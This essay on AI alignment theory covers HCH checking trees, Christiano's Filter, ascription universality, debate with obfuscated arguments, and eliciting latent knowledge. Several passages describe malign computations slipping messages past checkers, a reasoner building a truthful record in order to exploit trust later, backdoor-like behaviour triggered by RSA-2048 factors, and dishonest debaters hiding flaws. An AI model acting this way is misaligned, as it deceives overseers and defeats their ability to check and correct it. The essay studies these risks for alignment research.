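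A tree can check its own transcripts if each check covers only part of a transcript. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Filter splits the transcript of a 1,000-person run into parts of at most 50 people and gives each check a budget of 500. Each check is then at least ten times as big as the part it examines but half as big as the run. Checks of 250 people inspect the transcript of each 500-person check in parts of at most 25, and after about ten halvings the budget is down to one person. This avoids the circularity, provided that every malign computation that fits in a 1,000-person run has some part of at most 50 people that reveals it.

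It seems plausible that a checker would catch an attack with a coordinator. Somewhere in the tree, a copy is asking others how to get a message past the next reader, and his questions and the answers form a short record that makes the purpose clear. It seems much less plausible that a checker would catch a pattern that spreads through many short messages, each harmless to read, with nobody coordinating it. A checker could examine every part of such a pattern and find nothing wrong. Any proof that the induction works would have to rule this case out, and nobody has given one. A convincing example of the kind Shah asked for would show that it can't be ruled out.

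Another type of argument would defeat checks of every size. Christiano described it in 2016 while considering how to protect a group from arguments that convince people without good reason. Suppose an argument convinces Hugh. He then reads a description of how he was convinced and agrees that he was right to be. He reads a description of *that* judgment and agrees again, and so on. Further rounds of checking would not make such an attack harder. Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example. He was also unsure whether an argument that passes all these tests should count as unreasonably convincing, though he allowed that a plainly wrong argument might conceivably pass them.

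### Blue skin

*Universality and the “Filter”* (2021), a post written under Hubinger's mentorship, credits the idea of the Filter entirely to Christiano but applies it to a different danger. It tells a parable about an HCH team that works on social welfare. The team has proposed successful policies for a decade and has developed its own metrics for judging them. One day it proposes turning everyone's skin blue, because this scores higher on the metrics than any of its earlier proposals. The human council that oversees the team meets for longer than usual, supposes that the aim may be to end inequality based on skin color, and approves the plan. The treatment makes some people seriously ill, and customs that involve oiling the skin lose their meaning because oil runs off blue skin. A third of the world's skin is blue before anyone stops the program.

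In a second version of the story, two computations called Info and Trouble evaluate the plan. Info draws on health data and centuries of literature to look for the most useful ways to find out whether the plan is a bad idea, and passes the best ones to Trouble. Trouble rejects the plan, and the team stops after its fourth patient.

Nothing in this team is malign, and nothing in it "knows" that the plan will do harm, so the argument that an attacker's knowledge exposes it gives no reason to expect a warning. A checker could know everything the team knows and still be unaware of any customs involving oil. Info and Trouble succeed because in the story they have information from outside the team. *Universality and the “Filter”* does say that the Filter should look far beyond the information the checked system normally uses, but this is an additional requirement that universality with respect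 to the team doesn't satisfy.

Universality would have helped the council learn the real reason for the plan, which was that blue skin scored well on the metrics. The council approved the plan partly because it guessed at a sensible reason for it. The team knew the real one, so a universal checker would have known it too and could have told the council.

A commenter asked how this improves on simply telling the human overseers to be conservative, and whether it would take a great deal of computation. The council in the parable was already being careful and mainly lacked information, which partly answers the first question. The concern about computation is fair, because in Christiano's scheme each check may take k times as much computation as the run it inspects, each answer needs three checks, and the checks need checking as well.

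The post concedes that nobody has formally defined the Filter and adds, "I would barely say it exists." It leaves open what Info and Trouble are, which methods count as useful and what counts as problematic. It suggests that the Filter can manage without an ethical theory as long as people trust the human board and train Info and Trouble on that board's judgment, although in the parable the board approved the blue skin.

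## A reasoner whose insights cannot be explained

The Filter can expose an attack only if HCH can understand any computation of its own size with only modestly more computation. In 2019 Alex Zhu, who works on AI safety, questioned whether HCH can do this in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. Srinivasa Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician who compiled nearly 3,900 results and was famous for sudden insights he could not explain.

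One story about him concerns a street with houses numbered 1 to n. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and n is between 50 and 500. A tree of humans could find n and x without any insight. The two sums are equal when

2x² = n(n + 1),

so copies of Hugh could try one value of n after another until they reached n = 288 and x = 204. Another copy could confirm that each side adds up to 20,706. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction with another fraction in its denominator, and so on) that solves the puzzle for the whole class of such streets. To see why one exists, rewrite the equation as (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1. The ratio of 2n + 1 to 2x is then very close to √2, and cutting off the continued fraction for √2 at the right places gives 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408, which correspond to streets of 8, 49 and 288 houses. Ramanujan said he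 had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

Zhu accepted that explicit verbal reasoning can verify such results, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of Ramanujan's claims. But he saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions that led to them. If HCH is universal, it should epistemically dominate a theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. Zhu took this to mean HCH would have to replicate the prover's intuitions, though he said he might have misunderstood the requirement.

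### What understanding costs

Wei Dai had doubts about a fixed k because he guessed that HCH would have to work out why the prover succeeds and then reason the same way, which might require new theory. For instance, the prover might guide its search with a rough method for judging how likely an unproved statement is to be true. HCH might need a good general theory of such judgments before it could understand why that method works.

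Suppose, for illustration, that understanding a computation of N steps takes N^1.5 steps. The required k is then the square root of N, which is 1,000 for a computation of a million steps and a million for one of 10^12 steps. Even 1,000 is too high for the Filter's three-way vote, which requires k below about 577 even if plain HCH turns malign only once in a million runs.

The history of Ramanujan's notebooks seems to support Dai. In 2012, researchers were still discovering that passing remarks in them were deep results in number theory, which nobody had suspected for almost a century. But those researchers had only the notebooks, while a practical version of HCH could inspect every step the prover took. It is unclear how much that would help, because someone can have a complete record of a large neural network's calculations and still not know what any of them mean.

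Christiano's way of counting the budget makes the assumption easier to meet. In *Towards formalizing universality*, the typical hard case is a computation that searches through many programs, finds one that predicts well, and then runs it. The search counts as part of the computation. If the search takes a billion steps and the program it finds takes a thousand, a checker with k = 10 can use about ten billion steps to understand that program, rather than ten thousand. So the assumption depends on whether understanding a good program is much harder than finding it.

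Christiano thought that finding an argument for why a program works could be much harder than finding the program, and that an intelligible version of the argument could be much longer than the program. He also didn't expect every good way of reasoning to have a clean argument in its favor.

A commenter's proposed weaker rule would avoid the problem by blocking whatever the checker can't understand within kN steps. In mathematics this might do little harm, because HCH can check a proof without knowing where the idea came from. It would do more harm where the only support for an answer is that its source is usually right. For example, a geologist may look at a drill core and say the ground is bad for tunnelling without being able to explain how she knows.

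These losses compound as the tree combines answers. If Hugh needs ten answers and each has a 5% chance of resting on reasoning the checker can't follow, he gets all ten about 60% of the time. If the chance is 30%, that falls to about 3%. The actual losses would be smaller because he can rephrase a blocked question or use a rough guess, but someone using an ordinary AI system would not have to settle for the guess.

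### Trusting a reasoner on its record

Christiano did not think HCH had to reproduce every intuition. In a reply to Dai, he wrote that a universal reasoner may use an intuition simply because it works. HCH can ask, as a subquestion, how often the prover's earlier claims turned out to be true, and then use that track record to judge a new claim that nobody can check.

Whether this is justified depends on the probabilities HCH assigned before it saw the record. Suppose it gave 1% to the hypothesis that the prover is always right, 0.1% to the hypothesis that it is right only where people can check, and the remaining 98.9% to the hypothesis that it guesses and is right half the time. Twenty correct claims in a row practically rule out guessing, which would produce such a run about once in a million. The first hypothesis rises to about 91% and the second to about 9%. Further correct claims barely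 change either number, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

Dai worried that the second hypothesis could get a probability of almost 50%, which would be unsafe in a scheme that has to rely on such judgments many times. Even if the probability were only 9%, and HCH relied on twenty such provers whose reliability was independent, the chance that all of them were always right would be about 15%. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He also thought that a prover that is right only where people can check would probably not be catastrophic unless it was also optimizing to make the system fail.

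Christiano worried about a process that tells the truth to earn trust and plans to exploit that trust later. Its record would be flawless until then. HCH can't dominate such a process without knowing about the plan, and the process's outputs don't reveal it.

Universality was supposed to expose malign computations, because HCH would know whatever they know. When HCH can't follow a reasoner, it has to rely on the reasoner's track record instead, and that record looks the same whether the reasoner is honest or waiting for a chance to do harm. So HCH can safely use Ramanujan's intuitions without understanding them only if it has some other way to rule out a malign plan behind them. The same applies to a group of copies deep in the tree that has developed a method nobody outside the group can follow.

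Christiano described how HCH might look inside an unfamiliar kind of reasoner. His example is a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a table. Each row and column stands for a statement, and each entry is the probability that its row's and column's statements are both true. The program specifies the meaning of only one row, the one for the forecast. The entries must satisfy constraints. For example, if rain and having no umbrella imply wet clothes, then "rain and no umbrella" can't be more probable than "rain and wet clothes". Among the tables that satisfy the constraints, the program chooses the one with the largest determinant (a number calculated from all the entries) and reads its forecast from the corner.

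If the forecasts keep coming true, the rest of the table probably contains accurate beliefs too, and HCH has to find out what they are. It can search for what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which here is a guess about what each row stands for. With the right guess, HCH can compare two explanations of the program's success. Either the calculation happens to give good forecasts, or the world tends to match tables with large determinants. The second explains both why the forecasts come true and why the constraints fit what people already know, so a careful Bayesian might find it more probable and trust the other entries too.

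Christiano called this discussion speculative, and he only hoped that finding the right labels would not be much harder than finding the program. The example is also easy in one respect, because the table involves no deception. A process that planned to exploit HCH's trust could arrange its workings so that an innocent interpretation fitted best. Christiano was less worried about a reasoner that designs another reasoner, because HCH could first learn why the designer trusts its design and use that to understand the design.

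### Where to look for beliefs

A checker that can follow every step of a computation may still miss that its outputs are dangerous. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger imagines replacing a system that tries to deceive its programmers with a lookup table of the outputs the system would have given. The table is just as dangerous, but looking up an entry involves no scheming. Someone who ascribes beliefs only from a system's internal reasoning would therefore find no deceptive belief and might conclude that the table is safe.

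Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate, but the process that produced it can be hard to dominate and is therefore the real concern. This answers the objection to the definition but makes a practical guarantee harder to achieve, because in iterated amplification that process includes all the earlier rounds of training.

The table could also contain a harmful entry for a situation that has not yet come up. Christiano's approach to such dormant behaviour, as Shah summarises it in the Alignment Newsletter, is to train an adversary to find situations in which a model would behave unacceptably. The adversary can describe a situation without producing it. To test a model that turns on its users once someone factors RSA-2048, the adversary could specify a world in which the model sees the factors, without having to find them. It is not allowed to specify a world in which the model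 has already decided to kill everyone, since no model could behave acceptably there. Shah became more optimistic about the approach but still thought a guarantee would be hard to get, because the adversary would have to find every such weakness.

A more general objection is that behaviour alone can't reveal beliefs. The commenter who raised it had shown that one can't in general infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, even by favouring simple explanations, and thought that beliefs posed the same problem. A chess program that gives away its queen may be trying to win and misjudging the position, or judging it correctly and trying to lose.

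Christiano's definition requires HCH to dominate the beliefs under both readings, so no one has to choose between them. Arbitrary extra readings do no harm, so he was content to let people attribute beliefs about what will please God to a program that adds two numbers.

This is a good answer to the worry that people will ascribe too many beliefs, but they might also ascribe too few. If a theorem prover is telling the truth as part of a plan to earn trust, at least one reasonable procedure has to ascribe that plan to it. Otherwise HCH could dominate every ascribed belief and still miss the plan. Nobody can rule this out without a definition of "reasonable".

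### What iterated amplification would lose

Christiano believed that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is ascription universal. If it isn't, the model being trained may know something its overseer does not. The model could propose a tunnel design with a fault that only it has noticed, and the overseer would reward the design. The method might also produce weaker systems than ordinary training does, because the tree could not match insights that ordinary training finds by trial and error.

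Dai argued that full understanding would create its own problem. Machine-learning systems usually learn by gradient descent, which improves a model through many small adjustments. If the overseer understands everything the model is doing, the overseer is in effect programming it by hand through those adjustments. Anyone who understood that much could probably write the program more efficiently in other ways. AI systems free to design other AI systems by any method should do better still, but Dai presumed that even they would fall short of machine learning without safety constraints. He concluded that iterated amplification had little hope of being competitive.

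Christiano answered that HCH only has to know which facts the model knows, which is less than understanding everything the model does. His example was linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. A regression probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, yet running one is much easier than designing a linear model by hand. This distinction weakens Dai's argument, but a regression has no internal concepts that need translating. For a system that reasons like Ramanujan, finding out which facts it knows may take most of the work of understanding it.

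### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on experiments with debate, a method in which two debaters defend different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The researchers wanted a procedure that would reveal anything a model knows, and they referred readers to ascription universality for what "knows" means here. In debates about physics problems, they found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could find.

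They call these obfuscated arguments, and a version in formal logic shows how they work. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. The dishonest debater then splits each assertion in two the same way, which gives four assertions, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions and only one error. A judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

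An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, so the judge can't reject all such arguments. The researchers could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, though they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that debate may verify arguments too large for an unaided human to check, but those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

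Barnes and Christiano thought this might be an important limit on iterated amplification too. In a tree, the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is dividing a question into subquestions the model can't answer. It may be impossible to tell such a tree from a sound one without unpacking all of it. Their diagnosis also fits Zhu's case. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write out an argument a layperson could check, because their confidence comes from concepts and experience that the argument would have to leave out.

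In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, a protocol for dealing with obfuscated arguments. A prover divides a claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability, so the estimator doesn't have to know which subclaim is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that an honest debater can win using about as much computation as the opponent if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion.

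Many honest arguments are not stable. In a proof with a thousand independent steps that must all hold, lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion to about 37%. It is still an open question how often people can find stable arguments for the questions they care about. One commenter doubted that the protocol solves the physics examples from 2020.

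### Training a model to report what it knows

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report a fact it already knows. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show if it carries out a given plan. Under some plans, the camera shows the diamond in place only because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict the picture correctly, the model must in some sense know about the tampering.

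The obvious approach is to train a "reporter", a part added to the model to answer questions, on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer. This could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* expresses the model's internal information in human terms, and a *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video. The two give identical answers in training as long as people make no mistakes. If people do make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues were worried because nothing in the training data ruled out the simulator, though they did not show that training would produce it.

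In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved that this worry applies to every training method whose feedback depends only on an agent's behaviour. Even if all the feedback is correct, such a method isn't certain to produce an honest agent, meaning one that reports its own beliefs. It may instead produce an agent that gives the answers its evaluators would judge to be true. One of their examples is an AI system that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports include temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine, so the developers can't directly check its answers about sunshine.

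The theorem is about certainty, so it doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely. It also doesn't cover methods that use information about a model's internal workings to choose between agents that behave equally well.
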